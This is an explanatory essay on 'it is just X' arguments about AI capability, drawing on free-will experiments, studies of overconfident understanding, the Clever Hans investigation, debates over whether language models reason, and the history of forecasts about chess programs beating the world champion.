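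Research on free will offers a different idea. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006), the philosopher Eddy Nahmias argues that certain scientific explanations lead people to think their beliefs, plans and reasons have no effect on what they do. He calls this *bypassing*. People who hear that brain processes cause everything they do come to see themselves as like the child in an image he quotes from the philosopher Carl Ginet. The child rides in an amusement-park car that runs on a track but has a steering wheel. If he turns the wheel the way the car is already going, he may believe he is steering, although the wheel does nothing.

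He tested the idea with a story about the planet Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much like us. Each participant read one of two versions. In one, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause every decision an Ertan makes, and that genes and physical environment completely cause those processes. In the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause every decision, and that genes and upbringing completely cause those. The Ertans' decisions have complete causes in both versions, which differ mainly in the kind of cause. These were the answers of the 49 students whose results Nahmias reported:

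| | Brain processes cause decisions | Thoughts, desires and plans cause decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ertans can act of their own free will | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| Ertans deserve credit or blame | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

The differences are very large for such a small change in wording, but they depend partly on whom Nahmias counted. He excluded people who failed a comprehension check. Roughly a third of those who read the brain version failed, and 75% of those who failed said that the Ertans had free will. Including them would raise the figure for that version from 18% to about 37% and shrink the gap between the versions from 54 points to around 30. Many of these people seem to have rejected the story rather than misread it, since they often wrote that brain chemistry and genes can't explain everything we do. People can hardly respond that way to a chess program,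 because nobody doubts that it consists of code.

Nahmias also mentions the rival possibility that people think nobody can be free if earlier events completely cause every decision, and that only the brain version makes this causation clear. Readers of the psychological version may have assumed that the Ertans could still choose which thoughts and desires to have. In that case, the brain version lowered the ratings by making the complete causation vivid, and bypassing played no part.

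A later experiment helps decide between these readings, and also between bypassing and predictability. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, told students about Jill, who wears a brain-scanning cap for a month. Neuroscientists use the scans to predict every decision she makes with 100% accuracy before she is aware of it, including her votes for president and governor. When she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, they predict that too. The neuroscientists can't alter anything in her brain.

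Of the 122 students in the analysis, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 85% agreed that she was the cause of how she voted. Only 21% agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did, and those who agreed were more likely to deny free will and responsibility (a correlation of 0.59). In another version, the neuroscientists could change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When they did, 80% of participants said she lacked free will.

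So a person can be perfectly predictable from her brain and still seem free to nearly everyone. This counts against the view that predictability alone makes an agent seem like a mechanism, although the participants could not have predicted Jill's votes themselves and only heard that somebody else could. The result also counts against the rival reading of the Erta study, because about two-thirds of the students agreed that the scanner would show that brain states cause each decision, and those who agreed were no more likely than the others to deny free will. Still, the story about Jill states less bluntly than the story about Erta that earlier events completely cause what she does, and Nahmias and Thompson accept that a more explicit version might change some answers.

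They suggest the difference arises because people hesitate to hold someone responsible when the full cause of an action seems to include none of the person's reasons. In the story about Jill, she considers her vote and changes her mind, so readers can take the brain activity to be her reasoning. The brain version of the Erta story mentions chemistry and neurons but no reasons. Nahmias (2012) writes in *Free will and responsibility* that if the brain does everything and we don't understand how the mind is the brain, "it seems the mind has nothing left to do". He predicts that a better scientific account of how brains produce conscious thought would make brain-based explanations less threatening.

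Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, found a similar pattern when people judged ordinary human misconduct rather than imaginary aliens. Participants read about someone who had done something undesirable and about a cause in that person's past or body. They excused the person more when the cause was physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, than when it was experiential, such as abusive parents. They were also more likely to call physiologically explained behaviour automatic, and less likely to think that willpower and character were relevant to it. But people may treat these causes differently for reasons that have little to do with the level of description. For example, they may think of a chemical imbalance as an illness and excuse the person for being ill.

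Participants in these studies judged free will, responsibility, credit and blame, not capability. Those judgements can fall sharply while estimates of ability stay high. Both versions of the Erta story begin by describing the Ertans' science as far more advanced than ours, so the four out of five readers who denied the Ertans free will had no reason to doubt their scientific ability.

### Does bypassing apply to machines?

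This idea applies to AI only if people who hear about a program's code conclude that its goals or knowledge don't affect what it does, and it isn't obvious that they do. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe describes studies in which people imagine a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens. They tend to say that a person's actions in such a universe would not depend on her beliefs and values, but they say that a computer's output would depend on its data and code. Knobe concludes that people think of human action as a radically different kind of process.

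This result doesn't show that bypassing is limited to humans, because the question about computers isn't equivalent to the one about people. Data and code are a computer's mechanism, so asking whether its behaviour depends on them is like asking whether a person's actions depend on neurons. The equivalent of asking about a person's beliefs would be asking whether a chess program's moves depend on its wanting to protect its queen. Somebody could easily agree that the moves depend on the code and, for that reason, deny that they depend on anything the program wants.

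Dennett describes the same computer either as strategy-generators and consequence-testers or as transistors and switches. Comparing people's responses to the two descriptions would be a good test of whether bypassing applies to machines. If it does, the transistor description should lower judgements of agency and the strategy description should not. Wortham's results are consistent with this, since the terms on the robot's display allowed for the robot having goals.

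Researchers also disagree about which judgement comes first. Nahmias holds that people deny responsibility because they think mental states are bypassed. Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, argue for the reverse order. They had 60 people read about two universes, one in which earlier events completely cause everything and one in which human decisions are an exception, then asked each person about only one of them. A statistical comparison of possible causal orders favoured the one in which people first judge that nobody in a fully caused universe can be free or responsible, and then infer that beliefs and wishes have no effect there. The sample was small and the researchers varied neither judgement directly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

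If Rose and Nichols are right, something similar could happen with machines. A person may already believe firmly that a computer can't be an agent, and then treat the mechanism as the reason. The explanation would make a "just X" argument easier to state without changing anybody's mind. This would fit the experiments in which describing a mechanism had no detectable effect.

### Thinking that one understands more than one does

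People might also dismiss a machine because they overestimate how much an explanation has told them. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because people had discovered gaps in their knowledge while writing. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

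People with this illusion feel that they meet Turing's condition of being able to explain and predict the machine, though they don't. If predictability makes a thing seem mindless, feeling able to predict it may have the same effect. Weizenbaum's observer, who thinks "I could have written that" after hearing how ELIZA works, may well be right, but someone who thinks the same after a two-sentence account of a language model is wrong, because the people who train these models don't write the procedures that the models learn.

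Overconfidence doesn't push judgements either up or down. Chen's participants became surer of their ratings whichever video they had watched, and an enthusiast can be just as overconfident that a model that predicts text must understand the world. The illusion may therefore explain why people hold "just X" conclusions so firmly, but it doesn't explain why they reach that conclusion rather than the opposite one.

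Overestimating one's grasp of a mechanism is nonetheless the only one of these processes that leads directly to mistakes about capability, because it makes people trust predictions they have no good basis for making. Rozenblit and Keil did not test this with AI, but with devices such as zippers. Unlike a language model, a zipper has few parts, and a person who learns how they fit together can say exactly what it will do.

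### Protecting what seems distinctively human

Some people may think less of a machine because it performs well. Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human. When machines gain an ability, people can still see humans as special by giving more weight to the abilities that machines lack.

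The participants didn't need to know anything about how AI works to respond this way, so the finding is a serious alternative to the claim that learning a mechanism lowers people's opinion. The achievement alone might have led McCorduck's critics to raise the standard, and they might have cited the mechanism only to justify doing so.

This finding is limited as an explanation in two ways. First, Santoro and Monin's participants rated what is essential to being human, which is a judgement about people. A person can decide that morality matters more to being human than arithmetic does and still expect machines to become very good at arithmetic. Someone who changes their view of what is essential because machines are advancing has noticed the advance. Second, the finding can't explain an effect that appears when the machine has achieved nothing impressive. People don't feel threatened by a small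 tracked robot that reverses away from obstacles, so if an explanation lowered their opinion of it, the cause would have to be something else.

### How an experiment could separate the causes

These processes could all operate at once, so simply comparing people who have read an explanation with people who haven't would not distinguish them. An experiment would have to separately vary what people know about the mechanism, how well they can predict what the machine will do, and what they know about its achievements.

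Suppose researchers use a program that plays an unfamiliar board game. All participants watch it play for a few minutes, and a control group receives nothing else. One group reads an accurate account of the program in terms of numbers, multiplications and memory addresses. Another reads an equally accurate account of the same program in terms of the positions it aims for and the threats it checks. A practice group gets no explanation but guesses the program's moves, with feedback, until its members guess well. A news group learns only that the program has beaten the world's best player. The causes lead to different expectations:

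| Proposed cause | Whose judgements of agency should fall, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Predictability | The practice group, and readers of either account only as far as it helps them predict moves |
| Bypassing | Readers of the account in numbers, but not readers of the account in aims and threats |
| Overconfidence | Readers of either account who feel able to predict the program, even if they can't |
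| Threat to human uniqueness | The news group, although it has learned nothing about the mechanism |

To test overconfidence more directly, the researchers could ask half the readers of each account to write out, step by step, how the program would choose a move in a position they hadn't seen. If an illusion of understanding had lowered their opinion of the program, the exercise should raise it. The exercise should not affect people who see the program as less of an agent because the numerical account excluded its goals.

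The practice group's results could be misleading, because people who learn to predict a program also learn how well it plays. If they find that it makes the same blunder every time, they'll have good reason to think less of it. The researchers could control for this by using two equally predictable programs, one strong and one weak. If predictability itself lowers judgements of agency, practice should make both programs seem less like agents.

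Participants should also predict how many of the program's next 20 games against a named opponent it will win, and the researchers should then have it play those games. Without that forecast, the experiment would share the main limitation of the studies of free will and gadgets. Suppose readers of the account in numbers rated the program far lower on agency than readers of the account in aims and threats, but both groups expected it to win 15 games. The wording would have changed how willing people were to call the program an agent without making them underrate what it can do.

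## Does anything follow from "it is just X"?

Whatever leads people to make a "just X" argument, the argument itself may be good or bad. Written out in full, it has three steps:

1. The system is an X.
2. Nothing that is an X can do Y.
3. Therefore the system cannot do Y.

The argument "It just predicts the next word, so it can't reason" is missing the premise that nothing that only predicts the next word can reason. The word "just" stands in for that premise. Adding it makes the argument valid, but the premise covers every such system, so a single one that can reason refutes it.

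The first step is usually true, which helps make the argument persuasive. Language models do multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. But so does an untrained network, whose numbers are random and whose predictions are no better than chance. Since this description fits the network both before and after training, we can't infer from it what the network learned.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in Part I of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this mistake the *redescription fallacy*. Critics commit it when they argue that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because one can explain its operations in less abstract, more deflationary terms, such as statistical calculations or next-token predictions. One can describe a piano as a collection of hammers striking strings, but it doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. Millière and Buckner hold that such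 an argument needs evidence that a system defined in those terms inherently cannot model the capacity.

They are mainly interested in whether a language model could use the same processes as a mind. But to show that a system can't do Y, an argument must rule out every way of doing Y, including ways no human uses. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster without choosing its moves as a grandmaster does.

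Some sceptics accept this criticism. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that language models work very differently from people, but he calls the redescription move "too cheap". He points out that anyone who says a model only does linear algebra should admit that the computer doesn't really do linear algebra either, because underneath it is all logic gates. He tries to supply the missing step by arguing, from mathematical properties of simple language models, that they can't process language in the format people use. If he is right, we learn how the models produce language, but not how well they can do it.

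The X may also be only one part of the system. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models are next-token predictors at the level of mechanism, but recommends describing the whole system people use, including its tools. For example, GeneGPT, which connects a next-token predictor to online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while next-token predictors without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

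### "It has a simple objective" and "it is a machine"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reject two versions of the argument in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They call the argument "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

Some critics argue that a language model can't be doing anything as complex as thinking, because developers train it only to predict the next token. Hussain and colleagues reply that by this reasoning humans would be "just next-child producers", because natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring. The human case shows that a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' surroundings may have offered more to learn from than online text does. But people wrote most of that text, and a network that models their reasons for what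 they wrote could predict it better. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that training produces something more complicated than the objective.

This version also often starts from a false premise, because most models go through post-training as well. Hussain and colleagues note that most of the data and computing still went into next-token prediction when they wrote, but we can't work out what the finished system can do from how developers divided up its training.

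In the other version, critics say that it is an error in itself to attribute thought to a machine, because only humans can think. Hussain and colleagues concede that this is logically valid if thinking is human by definition, but they consider the definition too restrictive. Researchers have found it useful to extend words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" to animals. The definition also does not limit what a machine can do. A machine that answers every question in a logic exam correctly has passed the exam, even if only humans can "reason" by definition.

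### Confusing levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies them to language models. Ordinary addition shows how they differ:

| Marr's level | What it explains | Adding two numbers | A language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | Which problem the system solves | Finding the sum | Predicting the next token |
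| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps it uses | Adding column by column and carrying | Only partly known |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps | Pencil and paper, or transistors | Computer chips multiplying matrices |

Explaining a system at one level does not explain it at the others. Kelly thinks "pattern matching" describes a language model's task fairly well but gives almost no information about its algorithm. He compares it to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved a particular landscape.

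Many of a system's limits depend on the algorithm it uses. A child who adds by counting on her fingers will struggle with 348 + 275, while a child who has learned to carry will not. Both are "just adding", so nobody could predict from that description which of them will struggle.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes a similar confusion between the process that shapes a system and the procedures that result. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but the genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, so humans evolved ways of learning. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its mistakes. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding.

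In both cases, learning produces procedures that look nothing like the objective. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child then does sums by steps such as carrying the one. Alexander also cites research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a next-token prediction task. The researchers found that the model uses positions along spirals in a six-dimensional space to represent quantities such as the number of characters so far, and compares these quantities by rotating the spirals. Nobody could have worked out this method just from knowing that the model predicts the next token.

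Alexander admits that the popular comparison between next-token prediction and evolution is "slightly off", because it matches the outer process in humans with the inner process in AI. He considers the brain's own predictions a closer match. That match depends on predictive coding being roughly correct, but evolution alone shows that a simple objective can produce complex abilities. He goes further than his evidence when he writes that the learned procedures in both humans and AIs look like "good, normal thinking". The spirals show that the model learned a definite procedure for line breaks, but not that its procedures for other tasks resemble ours or work on hard problems.

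### "People are just neurons"

Several of these writers give some form of the *parity reply*, arguing that a similar description fits humans. Brains are collections of firing neurons, and people can reason, so some things made of simple physical operations can reason. This refutes the second step of the argument whenever X is broad enough to include us. Philosophers would say that the bare argument "proves too much", because it would also rule out human thought.

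The parity reply removes a bad reason for saying that a machine can't do something, but it doesn't show that the machine can. ELIZA also consisted of simple operations, and it couldn't answer a question about boats.

The comparison to the brain also doesn't refute a narrower second step, such as the claim that no system can reason if it has learned only from text. Humans learn from much more than text, so they aren't a counterexample. The critic would still have to defend the claim.

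*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues that a mechanical explanation is grounds for dismissing a mental one only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the mechanical one is better. Often they don't compete. Neurons and hunger can both explain why somebody opened the fridge. Likewise, a model that completes "2 + 2 =" is both predicting a token and doing an arithmetic task. Training a model to predict text does not stop it from learning to reason, though it may not learn to.

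Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for chatbots' reports of conscious experience. The training text contains many people's descriptions of their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions whether or not it experiences anything. In this case, knowing the mechanism does make the reports weaker evidence of a mind.

Capability is different from feeling, because a model that writes a correct proof has proved the theorem, however it did so, while a model that writes "I am in pain" may feel nothing. Knowing how the model works doesn't make the proof any less correct, though it can give us reasons to doubt that the model will succeed in other cases.

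### Critics who supply the missing step

For some critics, "just X" is shorthand for a longer argument. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, as they define it, is a relation between expressions and the intentions that speakers use them to communicate:

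M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intentions, so M consists of pairs (e, i). Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A system that learns only from text gets many examples of e but never an i, and Bender and Koller conclude that no amount of text contains enough information to recover the pairs.

They illustrate this with a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages of the two English speakers stranded there. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can make small talk and answer "Cool idea, great job!" when the other islander describes a coconut catapult. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

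This argument does have a second step, and Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt it from their criticism. Bender and Koller limit the argument to systems trained purely to predict strings of text, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning if its training connected text with something else, such as photographs. Many current models fall outside the argument because their developers also train them on images or on people's ratings of their answers.

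"It has no meaning" implies "it can't do Y" only if Y requires meaning. Bender and Koller consider a translation system trained only on separate texts in two languages. If it translated as accurately as other systems, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Anyone who takes the second view can keep the thesis about meaning whatever machines achieve, but can't use it to predict what machines will fail to do.

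Bender and Koller did make one definite prediction. They gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". According to Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the blogger Gwern Branwen soon tried their prompts on GPT-3, a larger model also trained only to predict text, and it got the arithmetic right. In this case the argument led Bender and Koller to underrate what such a system could do.

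Michael adds that GPT-2's mistakes were poor evidence anyway. A model trained to continue web pages may produce a plausible piece of a story instead of the right sum, even if it could do the sum. He regards the octopus as an illustration and stresses that the related claim about behaviour is weak. The claim is only that the system will eventually fail some test, so no number of successes can refute it.

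Other critics make no prediction about performance. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kinds of intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Søgaard (2025) disagrees and holds that both language models and chatbots have more than one kind of semantics. Whether a program written by a model runs correctly does not depend on which view is right.

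*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) is similar. It describes the "reasoning" of GPT-5.1 as an advanced feature built on token completion, and says such models do not genuinely infer the best explanation of a set of facts. Yet it predicts that newer models' explanations will be right more often, and says that adding an engine for this kind of inference would "only reinforce our point". This is a coherent view of the process, but it gives no reason to expect bad answers.

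People also say "just X" when they want evidence before anyone credits a machine with a mind. That is a reasonable request, since ELIZA's users saw insight in replies that a few rules had produced. Hussain and colleagues accept the need for caution but warn of an opposite bias, in which people prefer human advisers to algorithms that perform at least as well. A lack of evidence justifies suspending judgement, but not concluding that the machine has no mind. For questions about capability, the simplest way to get evidence is to give the machine the task.

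### Clever Hans

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed able to read, add and tell the date, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1904 a sceptic could have said that Hans was just a horse. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues tested the horse.

The investigators planned to ask questions when nobody present knew the answer. If Hans answered correctly, they would conclude that he could think, as his owner, Mr. von Osten, claimed. If he failed, they would conclude that he depended on signals from the questioner or his surroundings. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. They then repeated each sum with the answer known.

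| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tapping a number shown on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word among several | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

The researchers then fitted Hans with large blinders. He was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he definitely couldn't. Pfungst eventually noticed that after asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and when the taps reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without realising it. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

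Knowing this mechanism, Pfungst could predict behavior that would be very strange in a horse that could count. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Hans also started tapping when Pfungst bent down to write a note without having asked a question. If a questioner's head moved slightly too early or too late, the answer was wrong by one.

Someone who said "he's just a horse" would have been right that Hans couldn't add, but could not have predicted any of this. They would also have missed that Hans could respond to movements most human observers never noticed, from as far as three and a half metres away.

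### Predicting a failure

We can express the difference between these two kinds of scepticism with Bayes' rule. Let D be the deflationary account, that Hans reads cues, and R the richer account, that he can add. After a test,

odds of D against R = previous odds × P(result | D) / P(result | R)

where P(result | D) is the probability of the result if D is true. Suppose that a horse relying on cues gets one sum in ten right when nobody knows the answer, while a horse that can add gets nine in ten right. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds of D by 9, and each right answer divides them by 9. Hans gave 28 wrong answers and 3 right ones, which multiplies the odds by 9²⁵, or more than 10²³. The exact figure depends on the assumed rates and on treating the sums as independent, but it clearly favours D. Had he given 28 right answers and 3 wrong ones, it would have favoured R by the same factor.

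"Hans is made of muscle and nerves", by contrast, is true on both accounts, so it gives no reason to expect one result over the other. Grzankowski and colleagues make this point about language models. "It predicts the next token" is consistent with both a general ability to work out what people believe and superficial pattern matching. The pattern-matching account, however, predicts that small changes to a familiar puzzle will make the model fail.

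For some models, that prediction was right. In Part II of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a character has a false belief, for instance about where an object is. One researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic versions, but another found that its performance dropped sharply after minor changes. Bender and Koller cite a similar result for BERT, an earlier model whose high score on a test about arguments fell to chance when researchers changed the test so that certain cue words no longer helped. These results are good reason to doubt those models' abilities, but later models need to be tested separately.

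A deflationary account therefore gains support when it correctly predicts a failure that the richer account does not. Some failures are equally likely under both accounts. Language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model receives text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. A model could therefore get this wrong even if it could count. Pfungst ruled out a similar explanation for Hans's failures. The blinders might have bothered him, but he answered well while wearing them whenever he could see the questioner.

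## Chess programs were "just search": who foresaw how strong they would become?

Chess is a good test of how "just X" arguments affect forecasts. For forty years, people who knew how chess programs worked predicted in public when one would beat the world champion, or that none ever would. We can score those predictions because IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997.

### The arithmetic that made search look hopeless

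A chess program tries out moves and replies, scores the final positions and works backwards. Suppose it must choose between moves A and B, and its opponent has two replies to each. Higher scores are better for the program:

| Program's move | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Value of the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 1 | ? | At most 1 |

The opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for the program, so A is worth 3. The program wants the largest of these smallest numbers, which is why programmers call the method *minimax*:

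value = max(min(3, 5), min(1, ?)) = 3

The program never needs to fill in the question mark. Once it finds that the opponent can hold it to 1 after B, it can reject B in favor of A, whatever the other reply leads to. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, gives the same answer as a full search, but how much work it saves depends on the order in which the program checks moves. If the second reply to B scored 8 and the program had checked it first, it would have had to check both.

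A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves. A *ply* is one move by one side, so looking *d* plies ahead means scoring about 35^d positions. Pruning with ideal ordering cuts this to roughly the square root, 35^(d/2):

| Plies | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1,200 |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 1.5 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 billion |
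| 16 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 trillion |

Pruning therefore doubles the depth a machine can reach in a given time, but each further ply still multiplies the work by about six. A machine cannot search to the end of the game, because there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games.

Many people concluded that search could not produce good chess. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert quotes a manuscript by MIT professor Huston Smith, who thought a mechanical world champion was likely in checkers but considered chess "radically different". Smith denied that a computer could ever play "optimum" chess by brute force. He may well be right, but a program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat people. He also denied that a computer could look far enough ahead to judge which lines were promising, and he was wrong about that.

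Papert objected that such arguments left out the quantities. He wrote that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a theory of computation with no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, which is a difference of degree, and asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

### Simon, Dreyfus and Levy

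The best-known early forecast was thirty years too optimistic. In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Few people knew more about how chess programs worked, because Newell and Simon were helping to write one. They expected to succeed with *heuristics*, rules of thumb for discarding most moves, which they believed human masters used too.

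In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) pointed out that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and he blamed the way such programs work. He argued that a human player first "zeroes in" on an interesting part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then "counts out" the possible moves. A computer, he said, can only count out, so it runs into exponential growth. He thought heuristics wouldn't solve this, because all the existing ones either threw away good moves or left too many to examine. Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and that significant progress on games like chess would require an entirely different sort of computer.

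Dreyfus was right that Simon's forecast was going badly, and he may have been right about how people play. But he wrongly assumed that a machine without this human ability would have to play badly. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT that ran on an ordinary digital computer, and Dreyfus lost. His loss proves little, since he called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), but Mac Hack was also the first program to play as well as an average tournament player.

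Dreyfus protested that his remark about amateur chess was a statement of fact, not a prediction. This is a fair defence of the remark, but his claim about needing a different sort of computer was plainly a forecast. Papert thought the defeat left Dreyfus with a dilemma. Either Mac Hack was a significant development and Dreyfus's way of locating the limits of computers had failed, or it wasn't and the limits he described lay beyond the chess most people play.

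David Levy, a Scottish International Master, made a better forecast. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and Computer History Museum's *Endgame* records that he won in 1978. But in 1973 he had also written that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* contrasts this with a 1979 interview in which he was certain that a computer would become a "terrifyingly good" champion. The programs still worked by searching, but he seems to have changed his mind because of how hard he had to fight to beat one.

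Others were confident for longer. In 1976 Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and strong chess player, wrote that a current program could beat a master only through a freak blunder, perhaps if the master were drunk and playing fifty games at once. Two years later Chess 4.7, a later version of one of the leading programs, won a game in its match against Levy.

Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He assumed that championship chess required general intelligence, which implies that search alone could never be enough. He speculated that programs might one day beat anyone, but that they would not be exclusively chess programs. "They will be programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and they might say they were bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding this far-fetched even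 at the time.

### What is an extra ply worth?

While these arguments went on, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the effect of searching deeper. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a special-purpose chess machine that by 1980 could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In the late 1970s Thompson had Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. Nothing else differed, so the results showed how much the extra ply helped.

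We can convert these results into differences in chess rating. If a player scores a share *s* of the points, its advantage is

Δ = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

The four-ply version scored 16 of 20 points against the three-ply version, an advantage of about 240 rating points. The five-ply version scored 14.5 points against the four-ply version, an advantage of about 170. Thompson then played versions at every depth from four to nine plies against one another. The average gain was a little over 200 rating points per ply, but it shrank once the ratings passed about 2000, the level of a strong club player.

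Thompson later recalled that he had roughly estimated a program would be world class at 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched about eight. If each extra ply takes six times the work, searching four more would require 6⁴, or about 1,300, times Belle's speed, which is 207 million positions a second. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives the speed of the machine that beat Kasparov as 200 million, and its designers later reported that it typically searched every line to about twelve plies. The agreement is partly luck, because Deep Blue also followed some lines much deeper and judged positions better than Belle did. Thompson was also speaking in 2005, after Deep Blue had won.

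He knew the necessary depth, but to predict the date he also had to guess how quickly hardware would improve and whether anybody would pay for a special machine. At a computer chess tournament in 1982, he guessed that a program would take more than 20 years to become champion. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote a successful program for home computers, guessed 15 years, which was exactly right.

Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) made the boldest prediction from the trend in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of about 2600, and they were designing a successor to examine a billion. That speedup of about 1,300 times would let it search four plies deeper. At 200 points per ply, its rating would reach 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. With other improvements, they thought it might beat him "perhaps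 as soon as 1992".

They were five years too early, and they also overestimated how much extra speed would help. Deep Blue was about 270 times faster than Deep Thought, enough to search roughly three plies deeper. By their rule, it should have been rated about 3200 and scored five points out of six against Kasparov, but it scored three and a half. Six games are too few to measure a player's strength precisely, but the result fits Thompson's finding that extra depth brings smaller gains at higher levels.

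Kasparov did not trust the trend. In January 1988 a reporter asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Kasparov then conceded to Hsu's team that a billion positions a second might be enough to defeat most grandmasters, but added, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the best players to find and exploit machines' special weaknesses.

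### What specialists expected around 1990

The machines did have special weaknesses, and people who understood search could predict them in detail. Suppose a program searches exactly eight plies ahead and finds a line that wins a knight for a pawn on the eighth. If the opponent can take the knight back on the ninth, the search stops too early to find that reply, and the program plays for a gain it won't keep. Programmers called this the *horizon effect*. It could make a machine throw away piece after piece for no visible reason, which even weak human players don't do. Because programmers knew the cause, they could reduce the problem by having programs keep searching exchanges until the position was quiet.

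Such detailed knowledge could still produce a poor forecast. Robert Hyatt was one of the programmers of Cray Blitz, which won the 1986 World Computer Chess Championship. In 1989 he guessed that a program would beat the world champion in 2000, but by March 1993 he had moved his guess to between 2010 and 2020. He gave his reasons in an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993). He had spent years on the problem of the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can defend. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes is lost, and his program could not search deeply enough to tell which, though he could usually tell at a glance.

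Hyatt described this limitation accurately, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. Hyatt had judged the machine's overall strength by the part of its play he knew to be weakest. An opponent can exploit such a weakness only by reaching the right kind of position without losing first, and Hyatt believed Kasparov could withstand the machine's calculation of short-term threats until then.

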